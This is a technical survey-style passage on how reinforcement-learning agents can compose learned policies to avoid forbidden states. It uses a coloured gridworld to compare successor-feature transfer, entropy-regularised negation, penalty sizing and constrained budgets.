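### A detour that no known policy takes

In the coloured world, a weight of -1 for entering blue should send the agent round the detour, which takes six steps and returns 1.4. GPI sends it through blue instead. The table shows the value of each first move from the start, followed by each known policy:

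| First move | Then to red | Then to blue | Then to green | Highest | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, onto blue | 0.8 | -1.1 | -1.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Up, onto D1 | 0.6 | -1.3 | -0.5 | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| Left, onto G1 | 0.6 | -1.3 | -0.3 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Stay, or down into the wall | 0.7 | -1.2 | -0.4 | 0.7 | 1.3 |

The agent's values are correct. Entering blue reduces the return by exactly 1, as the designer intended. But going up has a value of only 0.6, because the known red policy turns back at D1 and crosses blue. The other two policies also turn back, so the agent never considers continuing along the detour.

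Raising the penalty to 3 does not help. Going through blue to red is now worth -1.2, so the agent goes left and finishes in green, for a return of -0.3. It obeys the ban but gives up a reward of 2 that it could have collected without breaking the ban. The agent switches routes at a penalty of 2.1, where the two are equally good.

No weights for entering blue or for the three endings will make the agent go up. For every known policy, going up first only adds two steps, one up and one back, so another first move is always better as long as steps carry a penalty.

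This problem can go unnoticed from some starting cells. The two routes from D2 to red are equally long. Suppose the known red policy continues from D2 to D3. An agent that starts at D1 then compares going up, which returns 1.5, with going back through blue, which returns 0.7. It goes up and completes the detour, so a designer who tested the ban only from D1 would conclude that it works.

This also suggests that the agent can repair the policy by learning successor features for the combined policy itself and then applying GPI again. From D1, the combined policy reaches red in five steps without entering blue, so going up from the start is now worth 1.4, and the agent takes the detour. But learning those successor features requires more experience or a calculation on a known map, so the avoidance is no longer zero-shot.

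Training the agent to take the shortest way to red that never enters blue, instead of the shortest way overall, would have avoided the problem. With a penalty of 1, it would go up from the start and get 1.4. With no penalty, it would still find the short way through blue, although none of its learned policies for red enters blue. From the blue cell, the avoiding policy moves straight to red, so stepping onto blue and then following that policy returns 1.8.

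From the start state, this one red policy gives the right behaviour for any penalty on entering blue. The agent loses a little elsewhere. With no penalty, an agent at D1 earns 1.5 by going round, when it could earn 1.7 by going back through blue. This loss is small compared with the loss from missing the detour altogether.

### Training only on things to seek

Barreto and colleagues tested whether an agent that had learned only to seek objects could also avoid them. The agent saw a simulated 3D room through a first-person camera, moved around it, and picked up any object it touched. The room held five televisions, five balls, five hats and five balloons. Whenever the agent picked one up, another of the same type appeared somewhere else.

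The training tasks had no negative rewards. The nine test tasks included all-positive, all-negative and mixed rewards. A mixed task could give a reward of 1 for the first type of object, -1 for the second and nothing for the rest.

The combined policies did well on tasks with negative rewards almost immediately, in some cases much better than agents that learned the task by ordinary methods. The researchers also ran a version that kept learning a new policy for the test task. When all the rewards were positive, the new policy added almost nothing. When some were negative, it gradually replaced the combination of old policies and earned more reward. One would expect this if the old policies gave the agent a good start but lacked some of the avoidance behaviour.

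The researchers measured reward per episode, which can hide violations on mixed tasks. If a hat gives 1 and a ball gives -1, an agent that picks up 10 hats and no balls earns the same as one that picks up 15 hats and 5 balls. On all-negative tasks, the reward is effectively a weighted count of unwanted pick-ups. Some of these pick-ups may have been accidents, since the agents chose a random action at least 5% of the time.

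Training only on things to avoid would be worse. Barreto and colleagues point out that if every training task had only negative rewards, standing still would be the best policy for all of them. The features could still describe any new task, including "collect hats", but the agent would never have learned to collect anything. Barreto and colleagues leave open which training tasks would give an agent a useful range of behaviour.

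### Practising avoidance

*Constructing a Good Behavior Basis for Transfer Using Generalized Policy Updates* (Alver and Precup, 2021) proposes one training task for each feature, with a positive weight for that feature and negative weights for all the others. With red and green items, for example, one policy learns to collect red items while avoiding green ones, and the other learns the reverse.

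They prove that, under certain conditions, using GPI to combine such policies gives the highest possible total reward for any weights. Each policy collects only its own type of item, so its successor features for the other types are zero. If the designer wants red items but not green ones, the policy that collects red items is enough. If the designer wants both, the agent can switch between the two policies.

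Alver and Precup gave an agent 50 steps to collect items in a 10 by 10 grid. They compared their two policies with the usual pair, in which each policy was trained with a weight of 1 for one type of item and 0 for the other. The usual pair failed on tasks where one type was wanted and the other unwanted, because the zero weight had taught each policy to ignore the other type rather than avoid it. The new pair did well on all 17 test tasks, and adding more policies did not improve the results.

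This is the most direct evidence that avoidance has to be part of the training, but it is a less complete test of bans. The researchers considered cases where both types had negative weights uninteresting and left them all out of the 17 tasks, so they didn't test whether the agent could keep away from everything. They also reported the total reward without a separate count of unwanted items.

The proof requires deterministic transitions and uses undiscounted reward. In further tests where moves slipped with probability 0.125 or 0.25, the new pair still did better than the usual one.

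The coloured world breaks two of the other conditions. The agent must not be able to trigger any feature with its first action, but it can step straight onto blue from the start. It must also be able to trigger each feature without triggering the others, but it can't end in blue without first entering it.

The recipe can still produce the missing detour there if the negative weight is large enough. Alver and Precup write that the exact values don't matter in their method, but their rewards include no penalty for steps. In the coloured world, training with 2 for red and -0.1 for entering blue would teach the agent to go through blue, for a return of 1.7.

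### Covering every set of weights

Another approach is to train policies until the agent has an optimal one for every allowed set of weights. Such a collection is called a convex coverage set. *Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features as a Basis for Optimal Policy Transfer* (Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva, 2022) proves that GPI is always optimal with this set, even when transitions are random.

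Their weights are non-negative and sum to one. The researchers say this loses no generality, because multiplying all the weights by the same positive number doesn't change which policy is best. But this scaling can't make a negative weight positive. A designer who wants to penalise blue has to put the minus sign in the feature instead, so that it gives -1 for each entry, and assign the feature a positive weight.

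Four policies, the three shortest routes and the detour, cover every set of weights from the start of the coloured world when the features are "ended in red", "minus entries into blue" and "minus steps". The agent in the earlier example lacked only one of these policies.

The method of Alegre and colleagues would find that policy. It looks for weights where the best policy learned so far changes, because training can improve the return most at one of these points. If only the penalty for blue varies, the change comes at a penalty of 2.1, where the red and green policies both return -0.3. The detour would return 1.4 there, so training on that task would add it to the learned policies.

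In a treasure-hunting grid where the only explicit penalty was for time, the agent needed to learn only three policies before GPI could produce all the others in the coverage set. In a four-room grid, Alver and Precup's independent policies did badly, which Alegre and colleagues attribute to discounting. But all the objects had zero or positive weights, so this comparison provides little evidence about avoidance. The researchers measured returns and how well the policies covered the range of possible trade-offs, but did not count violations.

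The number of policies in a coverage set often grows exponentially with the number of features. Alegre, Barreto and colleagues (2025) reduce this number in *Constructing an Optimal Behavior Basis for the Option Keyboard* by letting the weights change from state to state. A second learner, called a meta-policy, chooses the weights that GPI uses at each step. These can differ from the task's weights and can be negative even when the task's are not.

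This gives the agent an odd way to find the detour with only its three original policies. At the start, the meta-policy can briefly reward steps and penalise blue. Going up and then to green now scores highest, because it takes five steps and never enters blue. Once the agent reaches D1, the meta-policy can return to the real weights, and the agent carries on to red. This works only if the number of steps is one of the features, because with a fixed step penalty no choice of weights will send the agent up.

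Alegre and colleagues test for such gaps by fully training the meta-policy, then checking whether any single action would improve on its behaviour. In the coloured world with a fixed step penalty, going up from the start and then following the meta-policy returns 1.4, while the meta-policy's current choice returns 0.8. This improvement shows that the known policies can't produce the best behaviour, so the agent should learn another one.

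In the main experiments, the researchers again used only zero or positive task weights and reported only normalised returns. The method came close to optimal performance with two or three base policies in a simulated mining task. In a robot-arm task, its lead over the 2022 method grew as the researchers added features.

A further test came closer to a ban, because the agent had to avoid one type of item until it had collected every item of the other. Both the new method and the independent policies of Alver and Precup solved it, but the new method learned faster. The published measure was total reward, so it doesn't show how often the agents took an item too early while learning.

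### Reading the number of entries

Successor features make it easy to check for violations separately from reward. Without a discount, the total for "entering blue" is the expected number of entries. A designer can read this total for each known policy before the agent moves. It is one for the red policy and zero for the green policy. The combined policy needs its own evaluation because it may switch between the two.

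These totals are correct only if the environment behaves as it did during training. An agent that learned on a dry floor would expect never to enter blue on the way to green. If the floor became slippery, the first step left would sometimes land on blue, but the agent would still treat the route as free of violations, however large the penalty.

*Robust Successor Features* (Nikulski, Jonsson and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to environments whose transitions change. The agent receives the new reward weights and a description of the new transitions, and uses both to estimate values. The test environment was a 3 by 4 grid with a good ending worth 1 and a bad ending worth -1. The penalty per step ranged from 0.01 to 0.20, and the chance of moving in the intended direction from 65% to 95%.

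After training in four versions of the grid, the agent chose the best action in 93.6% of states on average across the full range. An earlier successor-feature method that doesn't represent changes in transitions reached 86.7%.

The weight for the bad ending stayed at -1 throughout, so the experiment tested new step penalties and new transitions, but not new bans. The researchers also did not report how often the agent reached the bad ending. Their accuracy measure counts a wrong move beside that ending the same as one in a far corner. Even a perfectly accurate agent might go to the bad ending because, as Nikulski and colleagues note, a high enough step penalty makes the nearest ending the best one, whether good or bad.

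## Negation when policies are kept random by an entropy term

The methods described so far assume that the agent always takes the highest-value action. Many reinforcement-learning systems instead reward the agent for acting partly at random. This makes negation easier to compute, because the agent no longer needs a separate value for every goal. It also makes a ban harder to enforce, because an agent rewarded for randomness will sometimes choose a forbidden action.

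### A reward for staying random

Entropy is a measure of how random a choice is. In entropy-regularised reinforcement learning, the designer picks a default policy, often one that chooses every action equally often, and the agent loses reward for departing from it. The reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$ becomes

$$r(s,a) - \tau \log \frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_0(a\mid s)}$$

where $\pi$ is the agent's policy, $\pi_0$ is the default and $\tau$ is the temperature, which sets how much randomness is worth. At a temperature near zero, this is almost the ordinary problem.

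Haarnoja, Pong and colleagues used this approach to train a robot arm to stack Lego blocks in less than two hours (*Composable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, 2018). They credit the randomness with better exploration, because the agent keeps trying every action but favours the promising ones.

To see the effect on "not blue", suppose the agent makes a single choice between blue, red and green, without having to walk anywhere. The default policy picks each a third of the time, and the temperature is 1. The reward is 2 for red or green and -0.1 for blue.

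| Policy | Average reward | Loss for departing from the default | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always red | 2.000 | 1.099 | 0.901 |
| Red or green, half the time each | 2.000 | 0.405 | 1.595 |
| Blue 5.8%, red and green 47.1% each | 1.879 | 0.225 | 1.654 |
| The default | 1.300 | 0 | 1.300 |

The third policy is the best possible one. The agent could avoid blue completely, but it would earn slightly less.

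Two formulas give the best policy and its value:

$$\pi^*(a\mid s) = \frac{\pi_0(a\mid s)\,e^{Q^*(s,a)/\tau}}{\sum_{a'} \pi_0(a'\mid s)\,e^{Q^*(s,a')/\tau}} \qquad V^*(s) = \tau \log \sum_a \pi_0(a\mid s)\,e^{Q^*(s,a)/\tau}$$

The value is a "soft" maximum. It is close to the highest Q-value at low temperatures, but every action contributes to it.

### Desirability and the soft "or"

The exponentials in these formulas suggest working with $z(s) = e^{V^*(s)/\tau}$ instead of the value itself. Todorov, in *Compositionality of optimal control laws*, calls this quantity the desirability of a state. On a map with deterministic moves, it obeys

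$$z(s) = \sum_a \pi_0(a\mid s)\,e^{r(s,a)/\tau}\,z(s')$$

This equation is linear because it only multiplies the unknown desirabilities by fixed numbers and adds them up, whereas the ordinary Bellman equation contains a maximum. Problems with this property are called linearly solvable. When such tasks differ only in their terminal rewards, solved tasks can be combined to solve a new one exactly. If a weighted sum of the solved tasks' desirabilities gives the new task's desirability at every terminal state, the same weighted sum gives it in every other state.

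Todorov proved this in 2009 for controllers that can set the probabilities of the next state directly. Van Niekerk, James and colleagues (2018), in *Will it Blend?*, extended it to agents that choose actions, provided that transitions are deterministic. The combined task has the terminal reward

$$r = \tau \log \sum_k w_k\,e^{r_k/\tau}$$

where the weights $w_k$ are non-negative and sum to one. This is a soft "or". With equal weights on "reach red" and "reach green" at temperature 1, ending in either colour pays 1.42, and ending in blue still pays -0.1. At temperature 0.1, red and green pay 1.93. In the limit of zero temperature the weights stop mattering and the formula becomes the ordinary "or".

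At higher temperatures, the weights determine how strongly the agent favors one task over another. Van Niekerk and colleagues combined "collect the beige square" with "collect the purple circle" in their video game, and changing the weights changed how often the agent collected each. Todorov combined controllers for reaching two targets with a simulated arm. The hand went to one target or the other depending on where it started, and could switch targets if something pushed it off course.

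### Averaging for "and"

There is no equally simple formula for "and". Haarnoja and colleagues approximate it by averaging the Q-values of two tasks. In the one-step choice, averaging "blue or red" with "red or green" gives a Q-value of 2 for red and 0.95 each for blue and green. The agent then picks red 59% of the time, compared with 80% under a true "and", which would give blue and green a reward of -0.1 each.

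Averaging also goes wrong in a second way when the agent has more than one decision to make. Suppose a door leads to a room where the agent has to choose between blue and green, and the default policy picks each half the time. At temperature 1, the room is worth 1.42 on both "reach blue" and "reach green", so averaging the two values gives 1.42. But the agent can reach only one of the colors. If the reward is the average of the two tasks' rewards, the agent gets a reward of 0.95 for either color, so the room is worth only 0.95.

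Hunt, Barreto and colleagues (2018), in *Composing Entropic Policies using Divergence Correction*, call averaging "optimistic" for this reason. They show how to learn the exact correction, which depends on how much the two policies disagree. For the final choice in the room, it is

$$-\tau \log \sum_a \sqrt{\pi_1(a)\,\pi_2(a)} = 0.47$$

and 1.42 - 0.47 = 0.95. Over a longer run, the correction also has to include later disagreements. It becomes much harder to estimate with more than two tasks, and it makes the average of the rewards exact, not the "and".

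Haarnoja and colleagues had already used this kind of disagreement to bound how far the combined policy can fall short. Two deterministic policies that differ at all have infinite disagreement, so the bound is uninformative for them. Random policies overlap more, so the researchers expect them to combine better.

They tested this on the robot arm by combining a block-stacking policy with a separately trained policy for avoiding a fixed obstacle. The stacking policy alone hit the obstacle in all 10 runs but still stacked the blocks in three. The avoidance policy alone never stacked them. The combined policy avoided the obstacle and stacked the blocks in all 10 runs.

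This is encouraging for avoidance, but the robot learned "avoid the obstacle" as a separate task, not by negating another one. The avoidance policy also earned reward for moving towards the target block, so the two policies probably produced similar movements along much of the route. Ten runs are too few to rule out occasional collisions.

### An exact "not"

The complement has an exact formula, but only if the agent applies it to desirabilities. In the one-step choice at temperature 1, the figures are:

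| Task | Value | Desirability |
|---|---|---|
| Universal | 2.00 | 7.389 |
| Empty | -0.10 | 0.905 |
| Reach blue | 1.12 | 3.066 |
| Universal + empty - reach blue | 0.78 | 5.228 |
| Correct answer for "not blue" | 1.65 | 5.228 |

The formula works on desirabilities because each one is an average over the three endings. Blue gets 7.389 + 0.905 - 7.389 = 0.905, while red and green each get 7.389 + 0.905 - 0.905 = 7.389. This swaps the high and low amounts, as negation should, and averaging preserves the swap. The formula doesn't work on values because they are logarithms of averages, and adding and subtracting logarithms doesn't give the logarithm of the sum.

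The same argument works for longer runs. The desirability of any state is a sum of contributions from the goals:

$$z_M(s) = \sum_g w_g(s)\,e^{r_M(g)/\tau}$$

The weight $w_g(s)$ is a sum over every route from $s$ that ends in $g$. Each route counts in proportion to its probability under the default policy, reduced by the penalties for moving. The weight doesn't depend on the task, so swapping the terminal rewards changes only the second factor.

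Take the full coloured world at temperature 1, with a default policy that picks each of the five actions equally often. The weights at the start are 0.156 for blue, 0.055 for red and 0.045 for green. The desirabilities are 1.891 for the universal task, 0.232 for the empty task and 1.244 for "reach blue". The formula gives 1.891 + 0.232 - 1.244 = 0.879 for "not blue", and solving that task directly gives the same value.

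Because the sum includes something from every goal, the agent needs only these three functions and no extended value functions.

The theorem of van Niekerk and colleagues does not cover this "not", because the old task has a weight of -1. Their proof still works if the result is positive, because it relies on the equation being linear, which is true whatever the sign of the weights. The result must be positive because only positive numbers have real logarithms. With exact values it always is, because no ending can have a lower desirability than it has in the empty task.

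The minus sign does change how the agent can use its old policies. With "or", Todorov's rule mixes them in positive proportions, so the agent could pick one at random in those proportions at each step and follow it. For "not blue" in the one-step choice, the proportions are 141% of the universal policy, 17% of the empty policy and -59% of the blue policy. The agent can't follow a policy -59% of the time, but it can calculate the probability of each action. For choosing blue, the universal and empty policies together contribute 52.9 percentage points and the blue policy subtracts 47.1, leaving a probability of 5.8%.

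### What breaks the formula

Negation on desirabilities stops matching negation in the original algebra once there is a third terminal reward. In the original algebra, an ending with a reward of 0.95 kept that reward under "not", so 0.95 could label unknown outcomes. On desirabilities at temperature 1, "not" changes the same ending's reward to log(7.389 + 0.905 - 2.586) = 1.74, which would make an unknown stairwell almost as attractive as a wanted goal. The reward that "not" leaves unchanged is 1.42 at this temperature, and it changes with the temperature.

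The formula also fails if tasks pay different rewards along the way. Suppose a route has two steps, each paying either 2 or -0.1, and the old task pays 2 and then -0.1. Its complement should pay -0.1 and then 2, for a total of 1.9. The formula instead gives

$$\log\left(e^{4} + e^{-0.2} - e^{1.9}\right) = 3.89$$

because rewards along a route add up, which means that their exponentials multiply. Swapping the rewards at each step is no longer the same as subtracting the totals.

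Random transitions cause a similar problem for an agent that chooses actions. It has to average the values of the states it might reach, and the average of logarithms is not the logarithm of the average. Todorov's equation remains linear with random transitions because his controller can change the probabilities of the next states directly, which a robot on a slippery floor can't do.

The last problem is estimation error. Suppose all three endings were desirable in the old task, so its complement is the empty task. The correct sum is 7.389 + 0.905 - 7.389 = 0.905. If the agent overestimates the old task's value by 0.12, the result is negative and the new value is undefined. At temperature 0.5, an error of 0.008 is enough. Lowering the temperature to make the agent less random therefore makes the subtraction more sensitive to such errors.

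Todorov got negative values when he approximated a problem with 24,520 interior states using 40 or 70 components. Some components were negative in places, and their combination was negative near the boundary, where the runs ended. He suggests using only positive components. To compute "not", the agent could store each goal's contribution separately and add up the ones it needs. This avoids the subtraction but requires learning one function per goal.

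### Reversing the sign instead

Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2023), in *Bounding the Optimal Value Function in Compositional Reinforcement Learning*, define "not" as multiplying every reward by -1. This is sign reversal, not the complement, although the paper describes its definitions as similar to those of the Boolean task algebra. They prove that

$$Q_{\text{NOT}}(s,a) \ge -Q(s,a)$$

so an agent that simply reverses its old values will never overestimate the new ones. The bound also holds without an entropy term, where it has a simple meaning. Reversing the old values gives the return that the old blue-seeking policy would get on the reversed task, and the best policy must do at least as well.

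In the one-step choice, "reach blue" is worth 1.12, so the bound is -1.12. Reversing the rewards makes blue pay -2 and the others 0.1, and the correct value is

$$\log\frac{e^{-2} + 2e^{0.1}}{3} = -0.25$$

The difference comes from Jensen's inequality. For positive numbers that aren't all equal, the average of $1/x$ is larger than 1 divided by the average of $x$. Here $x$ is the desirability of an ending. The average of the reciprocals is 0.782 and the reciprocal of the average is 0.326. Their logarithms are -0.25 and -1.12.

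The gap is 0.87, the same as the gap between 0.78 and 1.65 for the complement, because the complement's reward in this choice is the reversed reward plus 1.9. Subtracting values therefore gives a lower bound on the complement too.

At the choice, the agent still acts correctly, because the Q-value of each ending is its reward. It makes its mistake one step earlier, when it decides whether to go to the place where it will have that choice. It undervalues places from which it could easily avoid blue, because the old values are calculated as if it will usually pick blue there.

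Adamczyk and colleagues also give an upper bound, $-Q + C$, where the agent has to learn $C$. For sign reversal, their formula makes $C$ the value of another task, whose reward at each step is the expected gap at the next state. One step before the choice, without a discount, $C$ is 0.87 and the upper bound is exact. The bounds get looser if the old values are only estimates. An error of up to 0.05 lowers the lower bound by 0.05, but with a discount factor of 0.9 it can raise the upper bound by 1.

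An agent can find the exact value of a negated task through further learning. Adamczyk, Arriojas and colleagues (2022), in *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, prove that for any bounded change to the rewards, the new value is the transformed old value plus a correction, $K^*$. This correction is the solution of another entropy-regularised task, whose default policy is the one derived from the transformed values. The theorem covers both sign reversal and the complement, even when transitions are random or the agent receives rewards along the way.

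The agent can learn $K^*$ from stored experience, without acting in the environment again, if it can work out the new reward for each recorded step. In small mazes where the researchers combined two tasks with "and" or "or", calculating this correction took fewer iterations than solving the new task from scratch. But learning $K^*$ is still another learning problem, so the negation is no longer zero-shot.

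*Leveraging Prior Knowledge in Reinforcement Learning via Double-Sided Bounds* (Adamczyk, Tiomkin and Kulkarni, 2023) offers a check that takes less computation. It turns any estimate of the values into an upper and a lower bound by measuring how badly the estimate violates the Bellman equation. These bounds could show whether a computed "not" is roughly right, but they use the worst violation anywhere in the environment, multiplied by nine when the discount factor is 0.9.

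### Why "never" needs a zero

Even an exact "not" leaves the agent some chance of picking blue. In the one-step choice, the probability is

$$P(\text{blue}) = \frac{1}{1 + 2e^{2.1/\tau}}$$

where 2.1 is the difference between the two rewards. This gives 5.8% at temperature 1 and 0.7% at temperature 0.5. An agent that faced the choice ten times at temperature 1 would pick blue at least once with a probability of 45%.

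The number of unwanted endings also matters. With 20 unwanted endings, one wanted ending, and a default that treats them all equally, the agent would choose an unwanted ending 71% of the time at temperature 1, even though each is unlikely on its own.

The full map adds the problem of crossing blue on the way to somewhere else. These are the results for "not blue" from the start:

| Temperature | Runs that end in blue | Runs that enter blue at least once |
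|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 64% |
| 0.5 | 3% | 66% |
| 0.1 | fewer than one in a million | 90% |

At temperature 1, the agent ends in blue more often than it does in the one-step choice because blue is the nearest goal. Lowering the temperature almost eliminates these endings but makes the agent cross blue more often, since the best route to red goes through it. At temperature 1, an agent that always takes the most probable action also crosses blue on its way to red.

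A penalty for entering blue makes the agent enter it less often. If every entry gives -10 instead of -0.1, the agent enters blue in about one run in 14,000 at temperature 1. No finite penalty makes the probability of entering exactly zero, because an exponential is never zero and the default policy always gives the move some probability.

The formula for the best policy allows two ways to give a forbidden move zero probability. One is to remove the move from the default policy. Todorov requires the controller to give zero probability to anything that has zero probability by default, since the penalty would otherwise be infinite. If the default policy never steps onto blue and chooses among the remaining actions with equal probability, the agent at temperature 1 finishes in green in 89% of runs and takes the detour to red in the other 11%.

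However, the exact formulas for "or" and "not" work only if all the tasks share the same default. Removing blue from that default therefore bans blue in every task, including "reach blue". To switch the ban on and off, a designer needs a second set of desirability functions, learned with the other default.

The other way is an infinite penalty, which gives whatever it applies to a desirability of exactly zero. If it applies only to ending in blue, the agent never finishes there, but at temperature 1 it still enters blue in 58% of runs. If it applies to every entry, the agent never enters blue. But "not blue" then has different rewards along the way from the other tasks, so the agent can no longer compute it by adding and subtracting their desirabilities.

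Either kind of zero can also leave the agent without a policy. If someone blocks G1 and D1, every route from the start to an ending goes through blue. The start then has zero desirability, and the formula for the best policy divides zero by zero.

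## How large a penalty must be, and when to set a hard limit

An agent that earns reward for randomness will sometimes enter blue under any finite penalty. But if the agent always takes its best action, even a small penalty can keep it off blue completely on a deterministic map with a second way to the goal.

On the task "reach red", the route through blue returns 1.8 and the detour returns 1.4. If the designer adds a penalty for entering blue, on top of the usual 0.1 for the move, the detour becomes the better route once that penalty exceeds 0.4. With a penalty below 0.4, the agent still crosses blue on every run.

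The threshold depends on what the agent would do instead. Raising the reward for red to 1,000 would leave the threshold at 0.4, because both routes end in red. But if someone blocked D1, the agent's only alternative would be to finish in green for a return of -0.4, and the threshold would rise to 2.2, or to 1,000.2 with a reward of 1,000 for red. A designer therefore can't choose a penalty from the rewards alone.

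### A detour with its own risk

Suppose the detour runs along a balcony above blue, and the railing is missing at D2, D3, D4 and D5. Each time the agent enters one of these cells, it has a 5% chance of falling into blue. To keep the sums simple, an agent that falls returns to the same cell without using extra moves, and the penalty applies at most once per run. The chance of at least one fall on the way to red is

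$$1 - 0.95^4 = 0.185$$

With a penalty of $p$, the agent has three sensible choices:

| Choice | Return | Best when $p$ is | Runs that enter blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through blue to red | $1.8 - p$ | below 0.49 | 100% |
| Balcony to red | $1.4 - 0.185p$ | between 0.49 and 9.7 | 18.5% |
| Finish in green | $-0.4$ | above 9.7 | 0% |

No penalty makes the agent go to red without ever falling. The agent behaves the same way at any penalty between 0.49 and 9.7, so a designer who saw falls in 18.5% of runs and raised the penalty from 1 to 5 would see just as many. Raising it to 10 would stop the falls, but the agent would also stop going to red.

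The rarer an accident is, the larger the penalty must be to make the agent avoid the risk. If the chance of falling from the balcony were 1% per cell, 3.9% of runs would include a fall, and the agent would keep using the balcony unless the penalty exceeded about 46.

### The smallest sufficient penalty

*ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2024) defines the "Minmax penalty" as the smallest penalty that makes the best policy safe for every task in an environment, whatever the task's rewards. A policy is safe if it makes the probability of reaching an unsafe state as low as possible, which may not be zero. From the start of the balcony map, the agent can reduce that probability to zero by going to green, so a safe agent gives up red. If a wall blocked green, an agent that had to finish its run would have at least an 18.5% chance of reaching an unsafe state, however large the penalty.

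The first version of the work, *ROSARL* (2023), gives a formula for the reward that an unsafe ending should pay:

$$\bar R_{\min} = (R_{\min} - R_{\max})\,\frac{D}{C}$$

$R_{\min}$ and $R_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest task rewards. $D$, the diameter, is the longest expected time a run can take under any policy that always finishes eventually. $C$, the controllability, is the smallest non-zero difference that the choice of policy can make to the probability of ending safely. Suppose, roughly in line with the coloured world, that rewards range from -0.1 to 2, $D$ is ten steps and $C$ is 0.05. The formula then gives a penalty of -2.1 × 10 / 0.05 = -420. This is more than 40 times the penalty that makes the agent give up red, because the formula has to cover every possible task and starting cell.

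Dividing by $C$ accounts for chance. If the safer policy lowers the risk by only one percentage point, the penalty must be 100 times the reward the agent gives up by choosing that policy.

A penalty milder than the one given by the 2023 paper's formula can keep the best policy safe, although the paper claims that it never does. For example, if an agent makes a single choice between blue, red and green, the formula gives -2.1, but an agent that gets 2 for red already avoids blue when blue gives -0.1. The 2024 version replaces the exact formula with a lower and an upper bound. It also proves that estimating the penalty accurately is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly in every large environment.

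As a practical shortcut, the agent in *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL* (Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues, 2026) tracks the lowest and highest state values it has estimated so far and uses the difference between them as the penalty, so the designer has nothing to tune.

On the balcony map, this shortcut could give a penalty well below 9.7. With exact values for "reach red", the highest value is 2, at red, and the lowest is at green. The penalty slightly lowers the value of green, which in turn increases the penalty, until it settles at about 1.1. The agent would then use the balcony and fall in 18.5% of runs. If falling ended the run, as the theory assumes, the penalty would settle at about 1.5, but it would take a penalty of about 8 to make the agent give up red. A learning agent starts with poor estimates, so its lowest recorded value may be much lower and its penalty larger.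 But the size of the penalty would then depend partly on how badly the agent did at the beginning.

The 2023 experiments are still encouraging. The agent started next to lava in a grid, and the researchers varied its probability of slipping from 0 to 0.5. Without slips, a fairly small penalty kept the agent out of the lava. With more slips, the agent learned a larger penalty and took longer, safer routes, but it also failed more often, as expected given where it started.

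Another test used a simulated robot that had to reach a goal among hazards, where touching a hazard ended the run. When trained with three standard methods, the robot earned high returns but often hit a hazard, even though two of the methods set a limit of zero on hazard contacts. The learned penalty sharply reduced failures but also lowered returns somewhat.

When touching a hazard no longer ended the run, the learned penalty still reduced contacts during training, but the agent struggled to do the task while avoiding hazards. The theory in *ROSARL* covers only unsafe states that end a run. In a simulator, a designer can meet this condition by ending the run whenever the agent enters blue, so that a reward given at the end of a run can penalise entering blue.

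The method also treats all unsafe states as equally bad, which makes agents very cautious. The researchers suggest scaling the penalty down for lesser harms, so that breaking a vase counts for less than hitting a baby.

### Setting a budget instead of a price

With a penalty, the designer fixes the price of a violation and accepts however many violations follow. A constrained Markov decision process works the other way round. The designer fixes how many violations are acceptable, and training finds the price. Each violation adds to a cost $c$, which the agent counts separately from its reward $r$:

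$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}^\pi\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}^\pi\Big[\sum_t c_t\Big] \le b$$

Here $b$ is the budget. Suppose a fall or a step onto blue counts as 1 against the budget, at most once per run, and $b = 0.05$. The agent may then enter blue in 5% of runs on average. Always using the balcony would exceed the budget, because the agent would enter blue in 18.5% of runs. The best policy takes the balcony in 27% of runs, which uses the whole budget (0.27 × 0.185 = 0.05), and goes to green in the rest, which uses none of it. Its average return is about 0.09, compared with -0.4 for always going to green.

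The usual way to solve such a problem is to subtract $\lambda c$ from the reward, where $\lambda$ is a learned multiplier. Girstl, Mattick and Mutschler (2026), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations*, update it after every run with the rule

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \alpha\,(C_{\text{run}} - b)\big)$$

where $C_{\text{run}}$ is the cost of the run and $\alpha$ is the size of the adjustment. The multiplier rises after a run that exceeds the budget and falls after a run that stays within it.

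On the balcony map, the multiplier settles around 9.7, the penalty at which red and green are equally good. Just below this value, the agent uses the balcony and enters blue too often, which raises the multiplier. Just above it, the agent goes to green and the multiplier falls again. Over many runs, this produces the 27% mix. But a designer who freezes the multiplier when training ends gets an agent that always takes the balcony or always goes to green, depending on where the multiplier stopped. To keep the mix, the designer has to store both policies and choose between them at random before each run.

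Raising the multiplier to 9.7 also takes many violations. Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.1, the multiplier starts at zero, and the agent always follows the best policy for the current multiplier. It walks straight through blue in the first six runs, then uses the balcony for roughly 670 runs. By the time it first tries green, it has entered blue about 130 times. A real learner would probably need more violations.

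A budget limits the average over runs, so it doesn't protect any particular run. At 1,000 runs a day, a 5% budget allows 50 entries into blue. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) aim for limits that hold with probability one by making the constraint part of the state. In the coloured world, the state would then include how much of the agent's allowance was left.

In theory, a budget of zero is a ban, because a count of violations that is never negative and averages zero must always be zero. But it is hard to train with, because under the update rule above every violation raises the multiplier and nothing lowers it, so the increases from clumsy early runs are permanent. *SB-TRPO* (2025) describes a more general form of this difficulty, in which methods designed for soft limits either break hard limits or keep them by giving up most of the task. Sharpless, Hirsch and colleagues (2026),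 in *Dual-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Novel Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman Formulations*, also write that hard constraints often hurt performance and that methods with a multiplier need careful tuning.

### When the forbidden places move

A standard constrained agent learns the cost of its future behaviour as a single number, so it has to learn again if blue becomes harmless and purple becomes dangerous. Girstl and colleagues avoid much of this relearning with successor features. Their agent weights these features one way to get its expected reward $Q$ and another way to get its expected cost $K$, and picks the action with the highest $Q - \lambda K$. If the forbidden places change, it only has to learn new cost weights, which it can fit directly to recorded steps and their costs.

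They tested this in a maze with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, a time penalty of 0.01 per step and a cost of 1 for each step in a marked area. The agent adapted to a new layout of costs within a few interactions, and on a fixed layout it performed about as well as established methods. However, each run had a cost budget of 5, so the agent could spend several steps in marked areas without exceeding its limit, and the experiment tested how it adapts to changing costs more than to changing prohibitions.

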